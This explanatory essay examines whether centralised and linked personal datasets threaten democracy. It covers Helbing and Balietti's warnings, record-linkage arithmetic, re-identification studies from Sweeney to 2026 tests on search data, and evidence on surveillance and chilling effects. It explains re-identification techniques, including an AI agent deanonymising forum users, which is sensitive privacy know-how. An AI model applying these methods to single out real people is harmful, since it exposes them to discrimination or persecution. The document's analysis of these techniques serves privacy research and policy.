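# Centralised personal datasets as a threat to democracy: linked databases, power over individuals and the safeguards against misuse

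## What is the worry about centrally stored personal data?

Governments, companies and clinics keep records on almost everyone in a modern state. A centralised personal dataset is a collection of such records that one organisation stores and can search as a whole, such as a population register, a national health file or the account data of a large internet platform. Critics argue that these datasets endanger democracy because whoever controls them can pick out individuals and minorities and act against them. The worry is older than the internet. Plans for national data centres set off public disputes in the 1960s and 1970s. The opposing case is also serious, since registers help states to pay pensions and trace epidemics, and some democracies have run central ones for decades without repression.

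### The basic terms

Personal data are information about a person who is named in the record or could be identified from it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses much the same definition, and in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep it while they revise the law, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2025) defends the view that data count as personal whenever someone uses them to single a person out, even without a name, partly because a name is often easy to add later. An identifier is a number or attribute, such as a social security number, that picks out one person across records.

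Three organisations might hold records on the same woman. The tax office has her name, address, employer and income. A clinic has her name, address, date of birth and notes on her treatment for depression. The maker of a weather app has her phone's location history, without her name. It shows the phone at one address overnight, at an office on weekdays, at a mosque most Fridays, and once in a square during a demonstration. The records do her little harm while they are separate, because the tax office does not know about the depression, the clinic does not know about the mosque, and the app maker does not know who she is. But the phone's overnight address matches the address in the other two files, and its weekday address matches her employer's. Once linked, the records describe a Muslim woman with a psychiatric history, a known workplace and an apparent interest in protest. That description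 may also be wrong, since the location history would look the same if she had only been changing buses in the square.

Joining files in this way is called record linkage, which means finding the records in different databases that belong to the same person and combining them. Halbert Dunn, who headed the United States National Office of Vital Statistics, recommended it in 1946. He wrote that each person has a "Book of Life" and that record linkage binds its pages into a volume. Medical researchers still quote the passage with approval, and *Data Linkage in Australia* is one example. Linkage does not require a single central store. A federated query, which is one search run across databases kept in separate places, can give an official much the same view of a person.

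If the police later ask the app maker for a list of phones that were in the square, that is function creep, the gradual use of data for purposes other than the original one. The Dutch study *Function creep and privacy* also counts linking systems with different functions as function creep. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Koops calls the change "imperceptibly transformative", stressing how hard it is to notice. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so nobody has an obvious occasion to object.

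### Helbing and Balietti's warning

Two researchers at ETH Zurich, Helbing and Balietti (2010), gave an early and unusually explicit statement of the danger in *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crises*, a white paper for the EU-funded Visioneer project. One section explains why honest people would want to hide anything, starting from the usefulness of minorities. New ideas begin with a few supporters, and a society that pushes everyone towards the average loses those ideas.

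Helbing and Balietti infer that exposing private lives would increase conformity enormously. They cite a laboratory experiment in which people guessed facts, such as the number of murders in a given year, for money. When the subjects guessed alone, their answers varied widely, but the range always included the truth. When they saw one another's estimates, their answers converged, often on a range that excluded it. The inference goes well beyond the experiment, which shows that people imitate one another but involved no one who had to fear being punished or having a file kept on them.

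Some of the twenty numbered points that follow concern everyday unfairness. Insurers could charge minorities more for inborn risks, or a single missed car payment could mark someone as insolvent in every connected system. Another point, especially important for stored records, is that norms change, so nobody can know today which facts about them will look shameful or suspect in thirty years.

According to point 17, certain internet companies probably know more about people than their friends and partners do, and may use that knowledge to steer what customers choose. According to point 19, the danger that minority opinions and preferences are suppressed grows "as large datasets containing private information are centrally stored" and as it becomes possible to connect different kinds of data. The argument is that knowledge implies power, that it would be naive to think people would not use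 it, and that, as the saying goes, anything that can go wrong sooner or later does. The paper also claims, without giving figures, that the internet holds more sensitive information, on more people, than the secret services of totalitarian states ever had.

The same paper recommends far more data mining. Its main proposal is a set of "crisis observatories", research centres that would process enormous volumes of data to warn early of financial crashes, epidemics, conflicts, crime and environmental damage. The observatory for conflicts would monitor discrimination against minorities. Another would look for people excluded from society because of their religion, health or language. A third would track extremist opinion in public internet forums to find hot spots, not individuals. This is awkward for the proposal, because detecting that a religious group is being excluded requires data that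 show who belongs to it.

### The safeguards in the same paper

Helbing and Balietti saw the problem and devote much of their paper to protections. A rare combination of features can identify a person even after names are removed, so they propose that data centres store different features on separate computers and let only programs that return coarse statistics read the data. The original data would stay encrypted except for the milliseconds of a calculation. A separate server, which the staff who handle the data could not access, would log every command.

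Detailed data should stay on a person's own device where possible. A phone could add a random error to its position before sending it. If the errors are independent, average to zero and have a typical size of σ, the average position of *n* phones is off by only about σ/√*n*. With errors of one kilometre and 10,000 phones, the average is off by about ten metres, so planners can see where a crowd is without knowing where anyone in it stands. But if a phone reports from the same bedroom on a hundred nights, with a fresh error each time, averaging the reports reveals its owner's home to within about a hundred metres.

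One proposal is for people to use online pseudonyms backed by a public registration office. Uncovering a real name in a case of severe crime would require the keys of two thirds of the responsible independent authorities, and the keyholders would change regularly. Files would carry an expiry date, and deleting the original would make every copy unreadable.

The law would require companies to publish a binding declaration of what they do with data before collecting any. People would opt in for a stated purpose and a limited time, and could inspect and delete their records for free. Fines for selling data without permission would be well above the likely profit. Independent centres would audit companies and take complaints.

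Many of these protections need an institution that stays honest. Splitting a key among several authorities protects well against one corrupt judge, but poorly against a government that replaces all the judges. The proposal also includes a procedure for forced decryption where contents seriously threaten public security, which could give access to whoever decides what counts as a threat. Keeping data on the device and deleting it early depend much less on anyone's good behaviour.

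### From the white paper to the Digital Manifesto

Three years later, after revelations about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies, Helbing (2013) returned to the theme in *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology*. He asked whether surveillance would lead to self-censorship and to discrimination against intellectuals and minorities, and proposed giving people ownership of their data and decentralising its storage.

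In 2015 Helbing and eight co-authors, among them the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, published what became known as the Digital Manifesto in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Its title translates as "Digital democracy instead of data dictatorship". The English version appeared in 2017 as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*

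By then the emphasis had moved from the suppression of minority opinion to the control of everybody's behaviour. The manifesto's main target is "big nudging", the combination of large personal datasets with small prompts that steer people's choices. It describes big nudging, together with the "citizen scores" that press reports then ascribed to China, as a totalitarian abuse of "centrally collected personal data". Criminals, terrorists or extremists may take over the tools, or a government may erode the system from inside by using them to win over undecided voters. The first of the manifesto's ten principles is to decentralise information systems. The second is to support informational self-determination, the right to decide in principle how others use one's data.

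The manifesto makes stronger claims than the white paper, and its evidence does not always support them. It concludes that whoever controls the technology can win elections. The most concrete support is a study of undecided voters in India's 2014 election, in which researchers changed the order of search results about the candidates. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that such manipulation raises a candidate's share of undecided voters by 20 percentage points. But the researchers showed everyone in a group the same ranking and needed no file on any of them. The study is a reason to worry about dominant search engines, but it provides little evidence about the dangers of personal datasets.

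### Four premises and how to test them

Without the claims about nudging, the argument comes down to this:

1. Records reveal who belongs to a minority, whether of religion, origin, health, sexuality or opinion.
2. Linking the records makes it cheap to single those people out.
3. Access to the records will at some point fall to someone who misuses it.
4. The people affected cannot see the misuse, or cannot resist it, in time.

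Therefore centralised or linked personal datasets endanger minorities, and with them the open contest of opinions that democracy needs.

A researcher can test premise 1 by comparing guesses drawn from people's records with what those people say about themselves. Political campaigns already hold such guesses. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes a breach at the US Republican Party that exposed data on almost 200 million citizens, including their suspected religion and ethnicity. These guesses may be wrong, but a persecutor may still be content with a rough list, and people wrongly included on it would become victims too.

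Premise 2 can be tested by the price and error rate of identifying people from their data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed names and direct links from their profiles, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. The users had openly linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so more secretive people would be harder to identify. Even so, the price is very low for work that could take a human investigator hours. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, objected to domestic surveillance, warning that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a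 full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

Premise 3 is the hardest to test because "at some point" sets no deadline, so no number of years without abuse can refute it. It can be tested if it is restated as a yearly rate. If the chance of abuse is *p* in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one abuse in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At one per cent a year, that is about 40 per cent over fifty years. Estimating *p* would require a list of all comparable registers, including the many that never made the news, and how long each has existed.

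The evidence so far is mostly case studies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by face recognition. According to reports cited in the paper, by 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, a very clear case of function creep. But the study looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work, so it cannot be used to estimate how often function creep happens.

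Testing premise 4 means measuring how long misuse goes on before someone outside discovers it, and checking whether a court, a newspaper or an election can still stop it. The cases that Sania and colleagues describe give mixed evidence. Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud system, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and dropped it after a series of bias audits. In the United States, police who search Flock Safety's network of licence-plate cameras must log a reason, but they often enter one too vague for an audit to find anything. That network is also fragmented, with no single owner of the data, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

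### Misuse by the holder, misuse by a later holder, and theft

Misuse by the organisation that holds the data is a different danger from unauthorised access by others. Writers on the subject often treat the two as one, and premise 3 could lead readers to make the same mistake. In Moscow the danger came from the organisation that held the data. Encryption does not protect people from an organisation that has the keys, so the defences have to be limits on what data it may collect and link, and outsiders who can check what it does.

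Personal data can be at risk even when their present holder is blameless. Helbing and Balietti point out that a company which uses its data lawfully can be sold or merged, or can change its terms, usually without telling its users or giving them an effective way to withdraw. An election or a foreign occupation can likewise put a state register under new control. The new holder takes over the passwords along with the files and need not feel bound by the old holder's promises. Only data that have already been deleted, or were never collected, are safe from a new holder.

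Theft is a different worry, because the holder and the public both want to prevent it. Helbing and Balietti note that several large sensitive datasets were stolen from British public institutions in 2009. A larger store is more valuable to thieves, but it can also be better guarded. *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (2026) recommends moving identity checks from loosely governed local websites to a secure central service with strict access controls, so that local agencies no longer need to publish personal information. This is probably good advice for preventing theft, but it also puts one organisation in charge of every check that used to go through a local office.

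## How are separate records joined into one file on a person?

A tax office's records on a woman usually differ in some details from her clinic's. The clinic may have her maiden name, and the tax office an address she left three years ago. Anyone joining the records has to decide whether the differences are errors or changes in one person's details, or signs of two different people. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Their methods need little information but produce a predictable number of wrong links.

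### From two files to a list of pairs

A linkage program first cleans both files by putting them into the same form. It separates first names from surnames, removes accents and titles, and determines whether 03/04/1985 means 3 April or 4 March. Many programs also replace each surname with a code for its sound, so that Meyer and Meier are treated as the same name.

Next, whoever is linking the records chooses which fields to compare. A good field is stable, has few typing errors and can take many values. Sex rarely changes, but two strangers will match on it about half the time. Addresses take many values but change when people move. A birth date never changes and has tens of thousands of possible values, so it is usually the most useful field.

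Comparing every record with every other would take too long, because two files of a million records each make a trillion pairs. Programs therefore use blocking, which means they compare only records that have a chosen detail in common. Blocking on birth date cuts the trillion pairs to about 41 million in the example below. However, if one of a person's two records has the wrong birth date, the program never compares them.

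Matching records is simple if both files contain the same identifier, such as a national identity number. The program links records with identical numbers, a method called exact matching. Suppose a million people have nine-digit numbers and clerks mistyped 2% of them in one file. About 20,000 people then lose their link. But only one in a thousand possible nine-digit numbers belongs to anybody, so a mistyped number usually matches no one, and about 20 records are linked to a stranger.

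### The Fellegi-Sunter rule

When records share no identifying number, the program has to compare their names, dates and addresses. Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, traces the modern approach to the geneticist Howard Newcombe, who compared how often a field agrees when two records belong to the same person and when they don't. In 1969 Fellegi and Sunter, of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, gave this probabilistic matching its mathematical form in *Theory for Record Linkage*.

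The rule needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people marry and move, and clerks make mistakes. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log<sub>2</sub>(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. One that disagrees adds log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative.

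The program adds up the scores and compares the total with two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between, called "possible links", to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two error rates the user will accept, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. But somebody still has to choose those error rates, which amounts to deciding how many people may have a stranger's record attached to their own. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds subjective.

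### A worked example

The values below are illustrative.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Score if it agrees | Score if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.6 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |

Two files that cover the same million people contain a million true pairs and almost a trillion false ones. If we leave the postcode aside for now, a true pair agrees on surname, birth date and sex with probability 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 0.912, so about 912,000 true pairs agree on all three. A false pair does so with probability 0.001 × 0.00004 × 0.5, or two in a hundred million, but there are so many false pairs that about 20,000 of them agree as well. If the program links every pair that agrees on these fields, about 2% of its links join records of different people.

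The scores give the same answer. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that the method is easiest to understand as calculating the probability that a pair of records is a true match. Each point doubles the odds of a match. The odds against a random pair matching are a million to one, or about −20 points. Agreement on the three fields adds 25.4 points, which brings the total to about +5.5, or odds of 46 to 1 in favour.

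A program can also limit each record to one match, a refinement Matthew Jaro introduced in 1989. This helps only partly, because if two women named Keller were born on the same day, all four pairings of their records agree on these three fields, and the program cannot determine which two are right.

A postcode can usually separate two strangers whose other details match. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, counted 29,343 five-digit ZIP codes for 248 million Americans, or about 8,500 people each. A million people would fill about 120 ZIP codes, so two strangers among them would share one about 1% of the time. If the program also requires the postcode to match, the 20,000 false links fall to 200, and only about one link in 4,100 is wrong. But the program also loses 91,000 true pairs, mostly people who have moved. It could recover them by accepting pairs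 that match on everything except the postcode, but about 18% of those links would be wrong.

People who have changed their surname are even harder to link. Among pairs of records that agree on birth date, sex and postcode but not on surname, about 43,000 belong to the same person and 200,000 belong to different people.

### Where the wrong links fall

The 2% error rate is an average, and some people face a much higher one. Fellegi and Sunter noted that agreement on a rare name is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. If 1% of the million people share a surname, each of them has ten times the average chance of sharing a name, birth date and sex with a stranger, and about 18% of their links are wrong. This matters for minorities because in some communities a few surnames are extremely common.

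The error rate also depends on how many people appear in both files. Suppose an office compares a list of 1,000 people who are not allowed to vote with a register of a million voters, and only 50 people are on both. The program finds about 46 of them. It also links about 20 other voters who share a name, birth date and sex with someone on the list, so 30% of the links are wrong. Such bad matches have wrongly flagged eligible voters in the United States.

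The arithmetic also depends on fields agreeing or disagreeing independently, which they do not do within families. If one person in fifty has a twin in the files, those twins alone produce 20,000 false pairs with the same birth date. Most twins also share a surname and a postcode while they are children. A first name would distinguish nearly all of them, so an organisation that wants accurate links has a reason to collect more fields.

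### Putting names on anonymous records

Re-identification puts names to a file that has none by matching its remaining fields with a second file that has both those fields and names. In the 1990s, most American states collected hospital records, which often gave a patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex but no name. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts with each voter's name. In 1997 she used them to find the medical records of William Weld, the state's governor.

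In her 2000 paper, Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and ZIP code together were likely to make 87% of Americans unique. The figure is less surprising given the number of possible combinations. She counted 55,480 combinations of birth date and sex. Including ZIP codes brings the total to about 1.6 billion, or between six and seven for every American.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found a lower share, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but could not explain the difference. Sweeney's way of counting probably explains much of it. She counted everyone in a ZIP code and age band as unique if they did not outnumber the possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 4,380 combinations. But if 4,380 people were spread across them at random, only about 37% would have a combination to themselves.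 Golle estimated the number of such people directly.

He also found that making the date of birth less precise gives a lot of protection. If a file gives only the month and year of birth, 4.2% of people are unique, and if it gives only the year, 0.2% are.

A person whose record is unique in a file must still be matched to a name. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a test in which Sweeney's team examined 1,130 volunteers of the Personal Genome Project, which collects people's DNA data. Sweeney named 241 (42%) of the 579 who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the project confirmed 97% of the names. The Future of Privacy Forum replied in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that her work does not discredit de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details. Golle's figures partly support that reply, since giving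 only the year of birth would have protected nearly everyone from this particular attack.

### Can an attacker be sure?

Defenders of de-identification also argued that most released files cover only part of a population. An employer who finds one hospital record that fits an employee therefore cannot rule out that it belongs to somebody else with the same birth date and postcode.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a statistical model to calculate how sure the employer can be. If on average λ other people share the target's attributes, the target has about an e<sup>−λ</sup> chance of being unique, and a match has about a (1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>)/λ chance of being right. For Weld, λ is about 0.545, so he had a 58% chance of being unique and Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being right.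 If the hospital file had also recorded that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

Rocher and colleagues used a model to estimate that 15 demographic attributes are enough to single out 99.98% of people in Massachusetts. The paper's abstract applies this figure to all Americans. An attacker would have to know all 15 facts about the target. When Rocher and colleagues tested the model on populations they could check, between 5% and 7% of the matches it rated as nearly certain were wrong. Still, 15 attributes are few by commercial standards. The data broker Experian sold access to a file with 248 attributes per household on 120 million Americans.

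Location data can single people out without any demographic facts. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million phones in a small European country, according to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*. The records showed only the nearest cell tower and the hour. The researchers picked phone users' location traces at random and drew points, each a place and time, from each trace until no other trace in the file matched them all. Four points were enough for 95% of the traces. When they blurred the time to a span of 15 hours, or the place to 15 neighbouring towers, half of the people were still unique.

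Critics of this study and a similar one on credit-card purchases objected that the files were small and that being unique in a file doesn't mean being identified. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) points out that someone who is unique in a sample may match someone else in the full population, and that an attacker still needs a source containing names to compare with. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymisation, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a file of some 20 million.

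*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) addresses the point about dataset size. Among a million people, four location points were enough to single out 98%. The paper's model projects 93% among 60 million, though the proven minimum is only 22%. El Emam's method, which assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, in one case predicted 30% uniqueness on the paper's data when the measured figure was about 70%.

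Other datasets give lower figures. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in Shenzhen, found that four points single out nearly 75% of them. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) examined logs from two large learning platforms and found that uniqueness levelled off below 60% for Duolingo and below 30% for EdNet. These figures are averages, and some students are much easier to single out than others.

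### Tests from 2025 and 2026

An identification technique that works on a small group may fail on a large one. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for the decline. If a technique correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000, it should identify only about 21% among 10,000. Forecasts for groups ten times larger than those already measured were typically off by about five percentage points.

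Some attempts at anonymisation fail on a national scale too. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, took a public file of 100,000 people's movements in Japan whose publishers had hidden the city and the dates. They identified the city as Nagoya by rotating and flipping the map until its crowded areas matched the city's population distribution. To recover the dates, they looked for weekdays when people moved as if it were a weekend. Five such days fitted Japan's public holidays only if the file began on 15 September 2019, and with that start date a sudden drop in activity fell on the day of Typhoon Hagibis. With the real places and dates restored, a few observations were often enough to single out individual traces. Naming the people behind them would still require an outside source, but *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) warns that AI agents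 now make that search much easier.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Google search data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competitors. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must anonymise the data. Alphabet must remove user identifiers and exact times, and drop queries containing any name or word that fewer than 50 signed-in users have searched for. It must also make locations less precise until at least 1,000 users share the same combination of place, language and device. Two teams tested data treated this way, supplied by Alphabet, and reached opposite conclusions in November 2026.

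In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) started with 98,501 named people who had taken part in public events such as conferences. They built profiles of these people from public sources and searched the anonymised dataset for their queries. Google confirmed matches for 0.094% of them, or roughly 93 people. Each match took about three hours and cost €105, which the team says would not deter an attacker. They still call the risk of re-identification insignificant, because the rate is below the 0.47% threshold they had set beforehand. They also note that the Commission's measures protect the people who search but not the people they search for.

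Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, concluded that the data are not anonymous at all. They analysed six months of searches, mainly from Ireland and Spain, and report many re-identifications using simple methods that a program could repeat. They prefer k-anonymity, which guarantees that every record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Alphabet had proposed a version of this, but the Commission rejected it because it would make the data too much less useful.

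Neither team tends to exaggerate the risk. El Emam co-wrote the first study, and Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, who co-wrote the second, had publicly disputed de Montjoye's credit-card findings. The results differ partly because the first team measured how often a search for a named person succeeds, while the second collected examples of success. An attacker looking for a particular journalist would very probably fail, but one willing to identify anybody can pick out the most revealing records. However, d'Entremont and colleagues also tried starting from unusual searches and had little success, so the difference in method doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

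### Linking without a central store

The hospital records and the voter list that Sweeney joined came from different organisations, and she needed only a copy of each. A federated query makes such a join routine. An official types a woman's name and birth date into one search screen. The system sends them to the tax office, the clinic and the police, and each database returns its closest match. The official then sees her income, diagnosis and arrests on one page, even though the records were never held in a central dataset.

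The search can also start from a trait. An official can search one database for everybody with a certain diagnosis, then keep only the people who also appear in a second database. If nothing limits the number of queries, the official can build a central database where none existed by saving the result of every search. Looking up a million people at ten queries a second takes about 28 hours.

When records are stored separately, a thief who breaks into one office gets only that office's records. Each holder can also log queries, refuse them or disconnect, so a new government would have to win over several institutions instead of one. Cryptographic methods can match records without revealing names, although the joined result may be just as revealing. But the holders protect people only if they are free to refuse. If one ministry runs all the databases, or a law obliges every holder to answer,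 an official can see as much as in a central database.

Federated queries match records on the same names and birth dates that would be used to build a merged file, so they attach strangers' records at the same rate. An official who sees only the finished page cannot tell how doubtful a match was. A person can ask to see a central file and have it corrected, but if the system assembles the page for each query and then deletes it, there is no file to ask for, and the same wrong link can reappear in the next search.

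## How does data about people become power over them?

An official who can see a woman's income, diagnosis and arrests on one page gains power over her only with a reason to pick her out and some means of hurting or rewarding her. Suppose a government wants to end protests against a new mine. Some 20,000 people support the protests, about 400 of them organise them, and the police have time to arrest 200. Records can help the government identify the supporters, rank them, act against a few and let the rest know what happened to those few.

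### From a record to a threat

Even when no single file lists a campaign's supporters, the police can build a fairly good list by linking several. A petition, bank transfers to the campaign and phone locations at a rally each reveal some of the supporters. The combined list will also include some strangers whose details happened to match. The police cannot make the list if nobody recorded this information, if the holders have already deleted it, or if the bank and the phone company are free to refuse to hand it over.

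A list of 20,000 names is too long to act on, so the police need to rank it. Call records show who is in touch with the most other supporters, which puts the organisers first. Other files show who would be easiest to put under pressure, such as someone with a tax debt or a temporary residence permit. One file rarely contains both kinds of fact, so linking files matters most at this step. If a rule kept tax and immigration files away from the police, they could still identify the organisers but would not know how to put pressure on them.

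If the police arrested 200 of 20,000 supporters at random, each supporter would run a 1% risk. If linked data identified the 400 organisers and the police arrested 200 of them, each organiser would run a 50% risk, for the same amount of police work. The government may not need arrests, because it can audit an organiser's taxes or delay her permit, and each decision will look routine. A court can stop this if officials have to give reasons. An auditor could also check whether organisers face more tax audits than similar taxpayers, but would need much the same linked data.

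A supporter who has seen an organiser lose her permit will reconsider attending the next rally. If she values attending at *b*, and expects a punishment of severity *c* with probability *q*, she goes only if *b* is greater than *q* × *c*. The government can raise *q* without arresting anyone else, because she can't tell which of her records the police can see. Her risk also depends on how many other people attend. With 200 arrests at a rally, it is 1% in a crowd of 20,000 but 10% in a crowd of 2,000, so everyone who stays at home makes attending more dangerous for those who go. Published limits on the police lower *q* only if people believe them.

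This last effect can occur without the others, because people may fear a database that barely works if they think it works well. A secret database deters nobody until somebody exposes it.

### What rulers do with better information

Much of the statistical evidence on governments comes from China. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) models a ruler who at first cannot tell opponents from loyal citizens. Arresting people at random would turn loyal citizens against him, so he spends money on services that benefit everybody, which keeps opponents from winning followers. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and save the money. The model predicts more arrests and fewer public services, which leaves loyal citizens worse off too.

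Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without them. Surveillance raised spending on public security and arrests of political activists, and it reduced the provision of public goods. The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have developed alike. If some received their systems early because unrest was already growing, part of the increase in arrests would have happened anyway.

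That concern is realistic. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined records of Chinese government contracts with data on local protests, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have already bought. In places where the police had bought more of the technology, less protest followed weather that usually favours it.

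Facial recognition can identify a stranger only if the police have a named photograph to compare with the face, so it depends on some kind of identity register. But neither study separates the effect of the register from that of the cameras and the extra police spending. Both also concern a state whose courts answer to the ruling party, where little can stop officials from acting against the few people they single out. The studies are therefore good evidence of what an unchecked government does with better information, but only weakly indicate how often an elected one would do the same.

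### From the local office to the ministry

*Data management for platform-mediated public services*, by Rychwalska, Goodell and Roszczynska-Kurasinska, argues that a central database also moves power from local departments to central government. A town that runs its own buses knows where its residents travel and what they need, which gives it something to bargain with. Once a ministry holds the same data, it may conclude it no longer has to ask the town. Residents then have to deal with a distant body they can hardly influence.

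Rychwalska and colleagues offer an argument but do not measure any such shift. Their argument fits the mine example well, since a ministry with its own copy of the records no longer needs a local clerk who might refuse. But local offices can be the oppressors too. Central access to local records helped Black citizens in the American South around 1960, when county registrars were keeping them off the voter rolls. The Civil Rights Act of 1960 made election officials preserve their records and show them to the federal government on demand.

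### Do people change what they read and say?

Germany's Constitutional Court based its 1983 judgment on informational self-determination partly on the prediction that people will try not to attract attention if they are unsure whether anyone is keeping a permanent record of their unusual behaviour (quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2025). Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or activity because they think someone may record it.

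The crowd-estimation experiment that Helbing and Balietti cite does not test this prediction, because it varied whether subjects saw other people's guesses, not whether anyone powerful saw theirs. The experimenters also paid for accuracy, so a subject who copied the others was probably trying to be right. Surveillance may also change only what people are willing to say, leaving their opinions as varied as before. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which the white paper mentions in a footnote, come somewhat closer to testing the prediction. His subjects often repeated an obviously wrong answer after hearing others give it aloud, but far fewer did so when they could write their answers privately.

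In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of her 255 participants that the US government monitors online activity, and asked all of them whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. Among those reminded, people who considered the monitoring justified were less willing to speak up when they thought others disagreed with them. This is direct evidence for the suppression of minority opinion, although the experiment measured only what people said they would do about one invented post.

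A larger test came in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney examined how often people read 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The data cover 81 million page views from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them in June 2013.

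| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in monthly views |
|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | −34% |
| The same without the article on Hamas | −24% |
| The 30 that raise the most privacy concerns | −26% |
| Articles on US security agencies and related topics | −7% to −19%, not significant |
| Articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | −2%, not significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

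The article on Hamas distorts the totals because its readership jumped during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Excluding that article and subtracting the 15% fall across Wikipedia leaves a fall of about ten percentage points. That figure is quite uncertain. The 30 most sensitive articles lost only 7 points more than the security articles in one version of the analysis, 18 points more in another, and 24 points more than the infrastructure articles. A statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another also do not prove that the two groups differ.

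Penney's claim of a lasting effect is weaker still. Monthly views of the terrorism articles had been rising by about 41,000 each month and then began falling by 26,000, but this reversal appears only when he leaves out the Hamas article. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the care of the study but notes that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That gradual shift could produce a slow decline, though hardly a sudden drop. Xie, Johnson and Gomez (2019), in *Detecting and Gauging Impact on Wikipedia Page Views*, explain that before-and-after comparisons become less reliable over longer periods because other events intervene. They credit Penney with using comparison articles, but prefer models that build the comparison in and show how uncertain it is.

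News events may also explain part of the sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and the murder of a soldier in London that May probably sent readers to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have faded by summer anyway. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

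Search data suggest a smaller effect. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends, an index of how often people search for a term, to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. According to Penney, searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the disclosures. Press reports said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this a wild exaggeration and described the fall as small but definite, and found only in the United States.

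Linking people's data may be enough to deter them from searching for sensitive topics. In March 2012, Google began combining each user's data across its services. Searches for sensitive topics then fell by roughly 3% to 7% relative to ordinary searches for a month or two, with the largest fall in searches about health. No government was involved, which suggests that people also worry about embarrassment.

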